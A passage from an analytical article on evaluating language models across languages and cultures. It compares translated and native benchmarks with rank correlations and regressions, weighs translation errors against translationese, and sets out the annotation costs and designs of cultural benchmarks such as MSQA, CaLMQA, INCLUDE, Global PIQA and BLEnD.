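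Wu and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores agree with human judgements. They ranked 30 models on eight widely used benchmarks in five languages, then compared each ranking with the one on Chatbot Arena, a website where people see replies from two models and vote for the better one. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

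In Chinese, the correlation was 0.47 for machine-translated MMLU and 0.49 for the version from Singh and colleagues, which uses human translation. For CMMLU, a test made from real Chinese exam questions, it was 0.68. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that localised benchmarks are crucial. Their results for four of the translated benchmarks make the picture less clear:

| Translated benchmark | Chinese | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
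|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, machine translation | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| MMLU, version from Singh and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The translated science and mathematics tests correlated better with Chinese votes than the Chinese exams did, even though one of them, ARC, was machine-translated. Wu and colleagues explain that reasoning depends little on language. That is reasonable, but it means that translation itself does not cause a benchmark's low correlation. The better translation of MMLU raised its correlation by less than 0.03 in every language, which also suggests that wording matters less than content.

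The study doesn't control for the models' general ability, a criticism Thellmann and colleagues make of earlier comparisons as a group. Strong models tend to do well on every test and also win votes. CMMLU might therefore agree better with the voters than MMLU does because it separates strong models from weak ones more cleanly, for example by being harder or less familiar from training data. To show that its Chinese content matters, one would have to show that it predicts the votes better than a measure of general ability does. The mathematics test is a rough measure of general ability, and it predicts the votes better than CMMLU does (0.86 to 0.68).

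The sample is also small, at 30 models. At that size, a correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value of about 0.43 to 0.84, and a correlation of 0.49 with about 0.15 to 0.72. Because both tests used the same models, the difference between the correlations is somewhat more reliable than these overlapping ranges suggest, but Wu and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

It is also unclear how much the voters cared about local knowledge. When Wu and colleagues sorted 10,000 user requests in each of six languages, writing tasks made up between 30% and 45%, usually followed by common-sense reasoning and programming. A vote for the model that wrote the better cover letter is not evidence of whether it knows how Chinese families celebrate the New Year. For this reason, and because CMMLU has its own questions as well as its own answers, we can't use the correlations to work out how many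 translated answer keys are wrong for China.

### How many answer keys are wrong?

*XLQA* (Roh, Ju and Lee, 2025) tested whether English answer keys hold in other languages. GPT-4.1 translated 3,000 English questions from existing benchmarks, including MKQA, into seven other languages, then searched the web and answered each version from the point of view of that language's speakers. Three annotators checked the answers that conflicted with the English key, and Roh and colleagues kept only cases where at least two agreed. For example, the English answer to "How long did it take the Twin Towers to be built?" is 11 years, which refers to the World Trade Center in New York, while the Korean answer refers to the LG Twin Towers.

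For 2,356 of the 3,000 questions, the answer in at least one language conflicted with the English one. The paper gives this as 73.9%, but 2,356 out of 3,000 is 78.5%. A conflict in any one of seven languages is enough for a question to be counted, so the share of wrong answers in the Korean key, for example, may be lower. But even if each of these questions had a conflict in only one language, on average 11% of the answers in each language would differ from the English key.

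That is much higher than Longpre and colleagues estimated for MKQA, their own benchmark, where they thought local context made fewer than 4% of answers wrong. Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a different answer. A Korean who asks about the Twin Towers may well mean the ones in New York, but Roh and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to look for a local answer, so their method may find conflicts where an ordinary user would see none. They also set out to build a benchmark of such questions, so their share may be higher than in a typical translated test.

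Roh and colleagues' test of models shows how hard it is to tell how many points a model loses because of wrong answer keys. Gemma 3 12B, a small model that is now old, gave exactly the right answer to 42.7% of the questions without conflicts and 20.1% of the questions with conflicts, averaged over the eight languages. Roh and colleagues attribute such drops to a lack of local knowledge. But in English, where the key had not changed, the model's score fell by almost as much, from 59.1% to 37.7%. The questions with conflicts seem to be harder in general, perhaps because many of them are ambiguous.

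A cleaner measurement needs questions whose answers are known to vary from place to place, and people who can supply each place's answer. *Location Not Found* (2026) has 44 such questions in 12 languages, which 16 bilingual annotators answered for 49 countries and regions. One question asks who the first president was, and annotators could record that it has no answer for countries that have never had a president.

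## When does a translated benchmark still tell us something?

Proxy validity is the extent to which a score on a translated benchmark can stand in for a score on a native one. A translated benchmark can keep every question and answer from the source culture and still rank models in roughly the same order as a native benchmark would. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know which of two models is better in Danish.

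Thellmann and colleagues ran their 29 models on about 2,800 MMLU questions per language, which DeepL had translated into Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish. They also ran the models on seven native tests, each paired with translated MMLU in the same language. These were the Danish and Swedish exams mentioned earlier (the Swedish set is called Skolprov), Estonian school exams, a quiz from Norway's public broadcaster, SwedishFacts, and two tests from INCLUDE, a collection of local exam questions. SwedishFacts has 1,292 questions about Swedish people and events.

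### How well the rankings agree

Thellmann and colleagues first compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of models. With 29 models there are 406 pairs. A pair agrees if the same model comes out ahead on both tests, and disagrees if a different one does. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total. (They used a version that also corrects for ties.)

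Tau was 0.89 for Skolprov, so about 384 pairs agreed and 22 disagreed. It was 0.82 for the Danish test, with about 37 disagreements, and 0.51 for SwedishFacts, with about 100.

Most of these figures are high, but they describe the whole field, from tiny models to very large ones, while developers usually want to choose among the best few. The five best models on Skolprov were also the five best on translated Swedish MMLU, but only one model was in the top three on both. The top three never matched in any of the seven pairs, and in five pairs the two top threes shared only one model. Scores at the top are often close, so some of this disagreement is noise, but a translated test is a poor way to choose among the best models.

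### Why rankings can agree when the content doesn't

Strong models tend to do well on every test, so two tests could produce a high tau even if they had no subject matter in common.

To allow for this, Thellmann and colleagues made two predictions of each model's native score. The first used only the model's size and its score on Belebele, a reading test in the same language where the answer to each question is in a short passage. The second added the translated MMLU score:

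- native score ≈ a + b × log(size) + c × reading score
- native score ≈ a + b × log(size) + c × reading score + d × translated MMLU score

They compared the two predictions by R², the share of the differences between models that a prediction accounts for. If translated MMLU contains information about the native test beyond a model's general strength and command of the language, the second R² should be clearly higher than the first.

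The gain in R² is hard to compare across tests because the first prediction was already nearly perfect for some of them. The last column of the table therefore shows the share of the remaining variation that translated MMLU explained, calculated by squaring the partial correlations that Thellmann and colleagues report.

| Native test | Culturally sensitive questions | Tau | R² before adding MMLU | Gain in R² | Share of the remainder explained |
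|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 14% | 0.89 | 0.856 | 0.128 | 89% |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 69% | 0.87 | 0.890 | 0.076 | 69% |
| Broadcaster's quiz (Norwegian) | 86% | 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.041 | 62% |
| School exams (Estonian) | 45% | 0.88 | 0.954 | 0.024 | 53% |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 17% | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.059 | 32% |
| Citizenship and residence test (Danish) | 95% | 0.82 | 0.951 | 0.009 | 18% |
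| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | 0.353 | 0.035 | 5% |

Skolprov is the best case for translation. Of its 545 questions, 340 come from licensing exams for health professions and 125 from a mathematics and physics test. MMLU covers all of these subjects, and dentists in Sweden and the United States, for example, need to know much the same anatomy.

The Danish test shows why a high tau can mislead. A model's size and its score on a reading test accounted for 95% of the differences in Danish scores, and neither involves any facts about Denmark. Adding translated MMLU explained less than one percentage point more, and that gain stopped being statistically significant when Thellmann and colleagues left out any one of the Cohere, Llama or Qwen model families. The tau of 0.82 therefore mostly reflects the models' general strength.

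This matters most when a developer is trying to improve a model. Training on Danish law and history should raise the model's citizenship score but leave its translated MMLU score about the same. A correlation across 29 models of very different strength does not show that the translated test would register the improvement.

The gain of 0.035 for SwedishFacts looks larger than the Danish one, but there was far more left to explain, and a gain of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.24). The Swedish results are particularly informative because Skolprov and SwedishFacts were both compared with the same translation of MMLU, using the same 29 models. The quality of the translation therefore can't explain why translated MMLU predicted Skolprov so well and SwedishFacts so poorly.

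The obvious explanation is that MMLU has questions about anatomy and none about Swedish celebrities, but the answer format may also matter. SwedishFacts is the only native test in which models write their own answers, while the others are multiple-choice, like MMLU. Recalling a name is a different task from recognising it in a list, and a model can lose marks for the way it phrases a reply. Thellmann and colleagues say that they can't separate the two explanations. That would require putting the Swedish facts into multiple-choice form, or finding an open-ended test with little local content. The Danish test is multiple-choice and its result is weak too, so content is probably at least part of the reason.

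The share of culturally sensitive questions in a benchmark is not enough by itself to tell us whether a translated test will predict scores on it. GPT-5.2 labelled 86% of the Norwegian quiz as culturally sensitive, yet translated MMLU was a useful predictor of scores on the quiz. Perhaps this is because a wide-ranging quiz rewards broad knowledge, which MMLU also measures and a reading test does not. If so, translated MMLU would be measuring a model's general knowledge, and it would not reveal an unusual gap in what the model knows about Norway.

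With only 29 models, all of these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the gain on Skolprov runs from 0.038 to 0.253. The study also covers only five northern European languages, spoken in countries whose school subjects and institutions are fairly close to those of the English-speaking world, so the results might well be worse for Sundanese or Amharic.

### Two opposite effects of wording

Translation also affects scores through wording, even where the answer key is right. Translation errors make questions harder, and sometimes impossible. Translationese can make them easier, because wording that stays close to English may suit a model that learned mostly from English text. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, express this as a sum:

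score on the translated test − score on the same test in natural wording = effect of translationese + effect of errors

The first effect tends to raise the score and the second tends to lower it. They can cancel out, so a normal-looking score on a translated benchmark is not evidence of a good translation.

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much translation errors affect evaluation results. Some of its examples are small mistakes that ruin a question. A French version of an MMLU question about morality translated "wrong" as "faux", which means factually false. A Danish science question asked about stopping time where the English asked about stopping distance. A Slovenian mathematics problem replaced feet with metres, so the calculation no longer worked. Switching to metric units can be a sensible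 adaptation for Slovenia, but only if someone also reworks the numbers and the answer.

In one study, language models marked the errors in 651 translated items from tests of general knowledge, school science and mathematics. Eight other models then answered the items in English and in translation. After adjusting for whether a model had solved the English original, models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer an item correctly if it had at least one marked error. With GPT-5.2 as the marker, 63% of the observations involved an error, which implies a loss of about 4.3 points overall. The ranking of the eight models was almost the same when based on the scores predicted without errors.

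GPT-5.2, the best of the markers, found only about 44% of the errors that professional translators had marked in a sample of 225 items. Errors may also be more common in long questions, since the automatic quality estimates in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* fell as translations got longer, and long questions may be harder in a second language even without errors. The 4.3 points are therefore a rough estimate, but the examples show that some errors make a question unanswerable.

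The evidence for the opposite effect comes from comparing translations of the same items. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each possible answer. The models answered Belebele reading questions and questions about whether one sentence follows from another, both in human translations and in a language model's. The models scored higher on the language model's translations in all 23 combinations of test and language, though only 12 of the differences were statistically significant individually. On Belebele, average accuracy rose from 94.1% with the human translations to 97.7% with the language model's, close to the 98.8% the models got in English. In Tamil, the gap to English shrank from 15.3 points to 6.2.

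Du and colleagues think the language model's translations are easier for the models because they stay closer to the English. Some of the human translations may instead contain errors or be less precise. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it has no independent check on which translation is more accurate. Either way, the choice of translator changed the estimated gap between Tamil and English by more than half, so a developer who had only the second version would think the model's Tamil was much better than would a developer who had only the first.

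The choice between official and machine translation matters less for well-made school questions. The OECD's PISA study tests 15-year-olds, and its translations are checked extensively so that versions are comparable. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and two Claude 4.5 models on 25 PISA reading and mathematics questions in 43 languages, using both the official translations and Google Translate versions. The Claude models scored 92.3% on the official translations and 92.8% on the machine translations, while GPT-5.1 scored 89.5% and 90.1%. The sample of 25 questions is very small, but machine translation evidently did not seriously reduce accuracy here.

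Hupkes and Bogoychev, by contrast, found lower scores with machine translation for all 11 of their models. Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. A PISA reading question comes with a passage, so a model can often work around a clumsily translated sentence. Hupkes and Bogoychev's questions require a model to recall a fact, and one mistranslated name can make that impossible. Even so, Hupkes and Bogoychev report a correlation of 0.97 between the model rankings from the human and machine translations.

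### An audit of translated Chinese questions

Lin and colleagues tried to measure translationese using Chinese versions of MMLU and Belebele. Nobody has the same tests in perfectly natural Chinese for comparison, so they used four indirect methods.

The first was back-translation. They had a language model translate the Chinese questions back into English, then compared scores on the original English and the round-trip version. If models rely on traces of the original English, they should do worse when the round trip has removed some of those traces. Three OpenAI models did 2.2 points worse on average, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 4.4. Without GPT-5.4 mini, which often returned no usable answer, the gap was 1.5 points and the interval included zero. The round trip also adds errors, so the 2.2-point gap probably overstates the effect.

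In the second method, a language model rated how visible the English source was in 30 questions. The result was uninformative because almost every question had the same outcome in both versions.

The third method compared translated Chinese MMLU with the Chinese part of INCLUDE, which comes from real regional exams. The three OpenAI models scored about the same on both. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen-Max, scored 7.8 and 12.5 points lower on the translated test, while a third, GLM-4.5, scored 4 points higher on it, which could be chance. The two tests use different questions, so the gap reflects content as well as wording. Such a gap would be expected if Chinese models were stronger on the material Chinese exams cover, and a developer in China who used only the translated test would not see that advantage.

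In the fourth method, a language model rewrote 119 translated questions in more natural Chinese without changing the answers, options or content. This method comes closest to isolating the effect of wording. The rewriting raised scores by an average of 2.5 points across five models, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1, so it may have had no effect. Scores rose by 10.3 points on items that Lin and colleagues classed as having a lot of "residue" from English, and fell by 1.5 on low-residue items.

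Lin and colleagues conclude that translationese affects particular items and that no single correction would fix a whole benchmark. But the contrast between their two groups of items is weaker evidence than it looks. Items counted as "high-residue" if all three OpenAI models got them right in English and at least one got them wrong in Chinese, and as "low-residue" if all three got them right in both languages. The same models then answered rewritten versions. A model that got an item wrong by chance will often do better on a second attempt, whatever the wording, and the models couldn't improve on the low-residue items because they had already answered them all correctly. Some difference between the groups would therefore have appeared even if the rewriting had done nothing. Lin and colleagues could have ruled this out by asking the original Chinese questions a second time, or by sorting the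 items by their wording before testing any model.

Natural Chinese raised scores on the high-residue items, whereas it should have lowered them if translationese inflated scores. This suggests that the translations were awkward or unclear. The audit therefore provides little evidence that traces of English in Chinese questions give models a large advantage, at least for this language pair and these models.

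### What a better translation can repair

Developers can reduce problems with wording. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, point out that many benchmark makers translated questions and answer options separately, which leads to mismatched grammar and can even give the answer away. In Winogrande, a model has to choose which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. In a language such as Ukrainian, an adjective in that sentence takes an ending that matches the noun's gender. If only one of the two nouns has that gender, the ending reveals the answer or points to the wrong one.

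Their system translates questions and options together. It produces several candidate translations, and a language model either merges them or ranks them and corrects the best one. They applied it to four benchmarks in up to eight languages of eastern and southern Europe. Scores were on average 3.42 points higher on Winogrande and 0.94 points higher on MMLU than with existing translations. A language model acting as judge preferred the new Ukrainian MMLU to Singh and colleagues' version on 8,750 of 14,042 questions, and preferred the older version on 2,016. So a translation judged better on most questions moved MMLU scores by about one point.

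One criterion for ranking the candidates was that a translation should preserve the original question's idea, as any good translation should. A better translation therefore fixes the wording and leaves the answer key unchanged, so the model that knew only culture A in the invented example would still get 100 out of 100.

### Which uses the evidence supports

Translated items are reasonable evidence when two conditions hold. First, people in the target culture would accept the answer marked correct, or the question names the culture it is about. Second, the conclusion is about an ability a model needs to answer the question, such as reading the language, and not about knowledge of the target culture.

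| What someone wants to find out | Do translated items help? | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know shared school and professional subjects in this language? | Yes | Check units and technical terms, and leave out national law and history |
| Does it understand the language? | Yes | Use questions whose answers are in the text, and compare human with machine translations |
| Can it use in one language what it learned in another? | Yes | Name the source culture, and ask the same question in both languages |
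| Which of several models of very different strength is better overall? | Roughly | Don't rely on the order of the top few |
| Does it know the target culture's daily life, customs or institutions? | No | The answers have to come from people who know the culture |
| Which languages or countries need more local training data? | No | Local questions can give a quite different order |

The second use is especially valuable for languages that have few tests of their own. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) machine-translated four language tasks into 198 languages. They found that testing only the languages researchers usually include overestimates how well models handle low-resource languages (those with little text available for training). This would be hard to discover with native tests, because most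 of those languages don't have any. Rajaee and colleagues still don't consider machine translation fully reliable for evaluation.

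## Why is it expensive to rebuild a cultural benchmark by hand?

Native tests are scarce partly because they take so much work. Translators can reuse a benchmark's questions and answers, but rebuilding it means finding people who know the target culture, having them write questions, establishing the right answers and checking everything, then repeating the process for each culture.

### The steps and who does them

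MSQA, which came out in July 2026, is a useful example because its creators describe in detail how they made it. It has 1,064 questions in 11 languages. The table lists the steps that any such test needs and how Chen and colleagues handled each one.

| Step | Who has to do it | What happened for MSQA |
|---|---|---|
| Finding topics | People who can read local sources and recognise what is specific to the culture | The team collected material in each language from encyclopedias, academic databases, official sites, dictionaries, news media, forums and folklore websites |
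| Writing questions | Native speakers | Native speakers wrote each question and answer in the original language and attached at least one authoritative source |
| Establishing the answer | Someone with a reliable source, or several local people who answer separately | Software searched for evidence, a language model checked that only one answer was right, and inspectors looked for one or two more sources |
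| Resolving disagreement | Someone responsible for the whole language version | A coordinator for each language settled disputes, and the team met once or twice a day to discuss difficult questions |
| Checking | Native speakers other than the writer | Native speakers checked the questions in several rounds, and a project lead reviewed every question at the end |
| Keeping items current | The same kinds of people, for as long as anyone uses the test | The team accepted only answers that don't change and facts established by the end of 2023 |

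Software helps with some of these steps, but most need someone who knows the culture, and it is hard to say who qualifies. Chen and colleagues call their inspectors "experts", but explain that this refers to language skills and education. Inspectors generally needed a bachelor's degree, and those who weren't native speakers needed an advanced certificate, such as the top level of the Korean proficiency test. That certificate shows that someone reads Korean very well, but not that they know Korean customs, such as those for funerals.

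*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), a study of how much everyday cultural knowledge language models can supply, had much stricter rules for annotators. It used two for each of five countries, and they had to be native speakers with good English who had lived in the country for at least ten years and whose parents were both natives living there. Strict rules make it more likely that each annotator knows the culture, but they also make annotators harder to find, and two people can't represent a country.

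MSQA requires answers that do not change over time. This removes the cost of upkeep, but it also excludes many things people need to know about a place, such as who is in government or what a bus ticket costs.

Even careful checking may miss errors. One of the example questions in Chen and colleagues' paper asks when Brazil became a united kingdom with Portugal, and the answer given is 1916, about a century too late. This may be a misprint that appears only in the paper, but if the answer key has the same error, a model that gives the correct date will be marked wrong.

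### What MSQA found

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest combined score of the 21 models, 68.7, well ahead of GPT-5.5 in second place. The lowest score was 26.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded all the models' answers, including its own, but humans who checked 600 of its decisions agreed with 98% of them, and the rate was the same for its own answers.

Models with similar overall scores often had very different strengths. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French, 16.9 in Thai and 11.3 in Chinese. Chen and colleagues conclude that a capable model can still have uneven cultural knowledge. That is probably true, but the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 51.0 in Thai and 43.9 in Chinese, and it would be odd for a newer model to have lost so much knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no definite answer to more than a third of all the questions, so it may have declined to answer many of the Thai and Chinese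 ones.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models' rankings on MSQA with their rankings on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions in English, and on a similar Chinese test. Qwen3.5 Plus ranked second on both of the other tests but eighth on MSQA, while GPT-5.2 ranked seventh on SimpleQA and third on MSQA. But Hupkes and Bogoychev found that their 11 models ranked in the same order on local questions as on translated English ones.

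The two results don't really conflict. Hupkes and Bogoychev used the same procedure to write both sets of questions, while SimpleQA and MSQA differ in language, subject and difficulty as well as culture. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao also judged the difficulty of MSQA's questions, and those they found easy could be revised or replaced. This may have lowered the scores of related models, such as the Doubao model that fell from third on the Chinese test to seventh on MSQA, but it can't explain why GPT-5.2 rose. The comparison therefore shows that an English factual test is a poor guide to MSQA rankings, but not how much of the difference is due to culture.

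The cost of writing questions also limits how precisely MSQA can measure a model's accuracy. Most languages have only 80 to 95 questions. If a model gets half of 80 questions right, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, and halving that margin would take four times as many questions. The 80 Portuguese questions cover both Portugal and Brazil, so there are even fewer for each country.

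### Why the cost multiplies

We can write the cost of a test made this way as a formula:

total cost = C × [F + Q × (w + n × a + r)]

Here *C* is the number of cultures and *Q* is the number of questions per culture. Each question costs *w* to write and *r* to review, and each of *n* local people charges *a* to answer it. Finding and training people in one culture costs *F*. With direct translation, the makers pay for writing, answering and reviewing only once, and each new language adds only the cost of translation, which is close to zero when a machine does it.

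Hupkes and Bogoychev's benchmark has 500 questions in each of 31 languages. Each question took four tasks (one to write it, one to review it and two to answer it), which makes 62,000 tasks in total. That count excludes choosing the topics, a pilot of 50 questions in every language, and the work on questions they later discarded.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a study of cultural values, paid annotation companies about $15 per participant-hour in China, $18.50 in South Korea, and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including recruitment and quality checks. If each of Hupkes and Bogoychev's four tasks per question took five minutes, which is only a guess, the 500 questions for one language would take about 167 hours and cost $2,500 at the Chinese price or $4,750 at the Japanese one. For 31 languages, the total would be between about $78,000 and $147,000. If ten people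 answered each question instead of two, there would be 12 tasks per question instead of four, and the cost would triple.

Little of this work carries over to the next culture. Chen and colleagues can reuse their list of topics, instructions and checking procedure in a new language, but they need new facts, new sources and new people who know those facts. English sources don't help much. The team looked for direct evidence in English for the answers to its 913 non-English questions and found it for only 43.

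### What projects have paid

Chen and colleagues don't publish their costs, but some other projects do. *CaLMQA* (Arora, Karpinska and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,471 questions, in 23 languages, that people from a particular culture are especially likely to ask. The questions need answers of a paragraph or more, so it is a different kind of test from MSQA.

For 12 languages with little text online, including Afar, Fijian and Wolof, researchers hired 29 native speakers through the freelance site Upwork. Each freelancer earned $7 for a test, then $0.65 to $1.00 for each question and its English translation. The 548 questions cost $833, or about $1.50 each.

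They bought answers in only one of these languages, Kirundi, for $2 each, because they considered it too expensive to buy them in all 12. Answers matter more than questions in a cultural benchmark, but at that price, answers to the other 495 questions would have cost $990, more than they had spent on the questions. A short answer would presumably cost less than a paragraph, but a benchmark may need several people to answer each question.

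Marking was even more expensive. No automatic method could judge whether a long answer in Fijian was correct, so native speakers compared three models' answers to each question. Each question took 20 to 40 minutes and paid $7.50. The raters judged only 20 questions in each of five languages, and the whole exercise cost about $720.

*CultureSynth* (2025), which uses language models to help produce cultural questions and answers, reports similar prices for human annotation.

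| Paid work | Project | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a question in a low-resource language, with an English translation | *CaLMQA* | $0.65 to $1.00 |
| Writing a long answer in Kirundi, with an English translation | *CaLMQA* | $2.00 |
| Judging three models' long answers to one question | *CaLMQA* | $7.50 |
| Annotating one question-answer pair, in seven widely spoken languages | *CultureSynth* | $0.57 to $1.71 |
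| One hour of a participant's time, including the company's costs | *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* | $15.00 to $28.50 |

At these prices, a few thousand dollars can buy a small test in several languages, but the prices leave out much of the work. In *CaLMQA*, the researchers reviewed every question themselves and asked for replacements when one was unsuitable, and the $833 doesn't include that time.

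Annotators for some languages are also hard to find, whatever the budget. Arora, Karpinska and colleagues found only one to three people for each low-resource language, and collected 75 questions in Fijian but 10 in Tongan. Myung and colleagues used a crowd-work site for some countries but had to recruit people directly for low-resource languages.

Two projects in Indonesia describe the difficulty of finding annotators in more detail, although neither was building a question-answering test. *NusaX* (2022) needed people to label the sentiment of texts in local languages that popular crowd-work platforms didn't support, so the researchers looked for them through university forums and language communities. They stopped at 10 languages because they needed at least two annotators for each. Some annotators stopped replying and had to be replaced, and one filled in the sheet on paper and sent back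 a photograph. *NusaWrites* (2023) had 892 candidates, but some of those selected dropped out, so recruitment continued throughout the project.

### Is it $50,000 or $11?

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *C-Mining* that finding cultural material in a million raw text entries would cost more than $50,000 by hand, $1,750 with a language model and $11.20 with their own method.

One method starts with Wikipedia articles in several languages. Software converts each article into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for articles similar in meaning, and uses them to group the articles. Articles about mathematics in different languages usually end up in the same group. The Chinese term "jianghu", which refers to a social and moral world in ancient China, has no close equivalent elsewhere, so an article about it is grouped mostly with other Chinese-language articles. The method keeps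 groups of at least five articles in which more than 80% are in one language. A language model then uses the articles in these groups to write training exercises for other models.

The $11.20 is the cost of renting computers for this search. The $1,750 for the language model pays for GPT-4o to read 500 million tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word) and write brief replies. The $50,000 for manual work is based on an assumed $0.05 for each of the million entries. At $15 an hour, $0.05 pays for 12 seconds of work, and in that time someone would have to read about 500 tokens and decide whether the entry was culturally specific. Reading a million entries carefully would cost far more than $50,000.

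Building a benchmark by hand doesn't require reading a million entries. MSQA has about a thousand questions, and writing that many would cost about $1,600 at *CaLMQA*'s rate of $1.50 per question. Zeng and colleagues name BLEnD as an example of manual work, but Myung and colleagues got its answers by asking local people, not by sifting through a million entries.

Their comparison also covers only the first step in building a test, since the $11.20 buys a list of promising topics but no questions or answers. Even if finding topics were free, local people would still have to write the questions and check the answers. The method also depends on having enough Wikipedia articles, and there is no Wikipedia in Afar.

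### Collecting what people have already written

It is cheaper to collect questions that local people have already written for other purposes. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) gathered 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 exams in 52 countries and 44 languages. The exams included school and university exams, professional licensing exams, and tests for driving and boating licences. Examiners had already written the questions, wrong options and answer keys for local candidates.

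Software extracted the questions, and native speakers compared them with the original documents, corrected mistakes and removed questions that needed a picture or table. They did this for 118,606 questions. The other 78,637 came from existing benchmarks. The native speakers were co-authors of the paper, so the expense of their time may not appear in a budget.

The main disadvantage of exams is that they cover what schools and licensing bodies want to test, which rarely includes customs such as what people eat for breakfast or how long they mourn. Romanou and colleagues classed only 16.4% of the questions as cultural, meaning the subject was tied to a region's history, language or social norms. Another 34.4% were on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the answer is the same everywhere. Most of the rest concerned law, professional rules or subjects where local practice might matter.

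Even these percentages are rough. Romanou and colleagues labelled whole exams because they thought labelling each question would cost too much, so a question about the date of the French Revolution would count as cultural if it appeared in an exam on Greek history.

The mix of subjects also varies by language because it depends on which exams people could find. In Thellmann and colleagues' comparison, the Lithuanian questions from INCLUDE were culturally sensitive far more often than the Estonian ones. A model may therefore score higher in Estonian than in Lithuanian only because the Estonian exams were easier or less local.

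Comparing exams within one country is more reliable than comparing exams from different countries. Romanou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's results on regional and general history exams from the same region. It did better on general history in every language that had both kinds of exam, except Telugu. However, GPT-4o is now old, and the general exams may have been easier.

Laws and medical guidelines change, so the answer key to an old licensing exam can be out of date. Many exams are also available online, so models may have seen the questions during training.

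Forum questions are closer to everyday life because they are things people really wanted to know, which is hard to achieve by asking someone to invent questions. Arora, Karpinska and colleagues asked workers to find popular question-and-answer sites in their languages and copy out culturally specific questions, along with users' answers. They collected 923 questions in 11 languages for $1,427, again about $1.50 each, although they gathered the questions for some languages themselves. But a popular answer on a forum isn't necessarily correct, and long answers are expensive to mark. The approach also requires a busy forum, which is why the 12 low-resource languages needed freelancers.

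### Volunteers

*Global PIQA*, the everyday reasoning test, relied on volunteers from over 65 countries, and the organisers offered them all co-authorship of the paper. They recruited through online communities, mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and wrote directly to researchers who had worked on particular languages. They announced the project in late June 2025 and asked for at least 100 examples per language by 15 September. They also answered questions and helped groups fix weak submissions.

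146 groups took part, and 128 of them drafted their examples without a language model. One group spent a month adapting sentences they heard from family and friends. Another read its examples aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural. The groups submitted about 31,000 examples, which would have cost around $46,000 to write at $1.50 each.

*Global PIQA* argues that researchers who put their names to a test have more reason to do good work than paid annotators. That is plausible, but the researchers still made mistakes. The organisers found that the labels in two datasets were often reversed. When contributors rechecked the final selection, they changed 7.3% of the examples in the original language and replaced 22 of the 100 in Malayalam because they made no sense.

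The languages a project like this covers also depend on who volunteers. It has 36 language varieties from South Asia but no indigenous languages of the Americas. The organisers had to remove the work of contributors at institutions under US sanctions, because publishers' rules would otherwise have kept the paper from being reviewed.

The amount of cultural content varies even more than the coverage. The organisers judged 59.9% of the final examples to be culturally specific, but the share was 100% for Korean and Amharic, 16% for Swahili, 6% for Sundanese and 3% for Canadian French. Many of the culturally specific examples mention a local dish or custom but can be answered without knowing anything about it.

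The best models got 92% right in Lingala on the questions translated from English, and 72% on those that Lingala speakers wrote. The gap could mean that the models are good at Lingala but have learned little about the lives of people who speak it, or that the Lingala group wrote harder questions than other groups did. Nobody can tell which, because each group chose its own questions.

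## Can the questions stay the same while each culture supplies its own answers?

Researchers can remove most of the doubt about results like the Lingala ones with a shared-question design, in which they ask the same questions about every culture and collect the answers separately from members of each. In the earlier notation, q stays fixed and people in each culture c supply a(q, c).

The best-known example is BLEnD.

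### From proposals to 40,000 answers

Myung and colleagues built the short-answer version in five steps.

1. At least two native speakers from each of the 16 countries and regions proposed questions, 10 to 15 on each of six topics. They had to avoid stereotypes, yes-or-no questions and, as far as possible, plain facts.
2. The team removed duplicates and anything that made sense in only one place, such as a question with a proper noun from a single country. That left 500 questions.
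3. They turned each question into a template, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", and replaced "your country" with the name of each place. Native speakers translated the results into the local languages.
4. Five people from each place answered each question in their own language, without chatbots or search engines. They could give up to three short answers. They could also reply that the question didn't apply to their culture, that it had no specific answer, or that they didn't know.
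5. One or two people per place deleted answers that made no sense, merged different wordings of the same answer (such as "go to bed" and "sleep"), counted the votes and translated everything into English.

Sixteen separate tests of this size would have needed 8,000 questions. Here, people proposed 10 to 15 questions per topic and place, or 960 to 1,440 in total (more if each person wrote that many), and 500 of them were used in all 16 places. This still required 500 × 16 × 5 = 40,000 answers, before any checking. At 20 seconds each, they would take about 220 hours.

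The cost formula for hand-built tests changes accordingly. With *t* as the price of translating a question, it becomes:

total cost = Q × w + C × [F + Q × (t + n × a + r)]

The cost of writing, *w*, no longer multiplies with the number of cultures. Recruiting, answering and reviewing still do.

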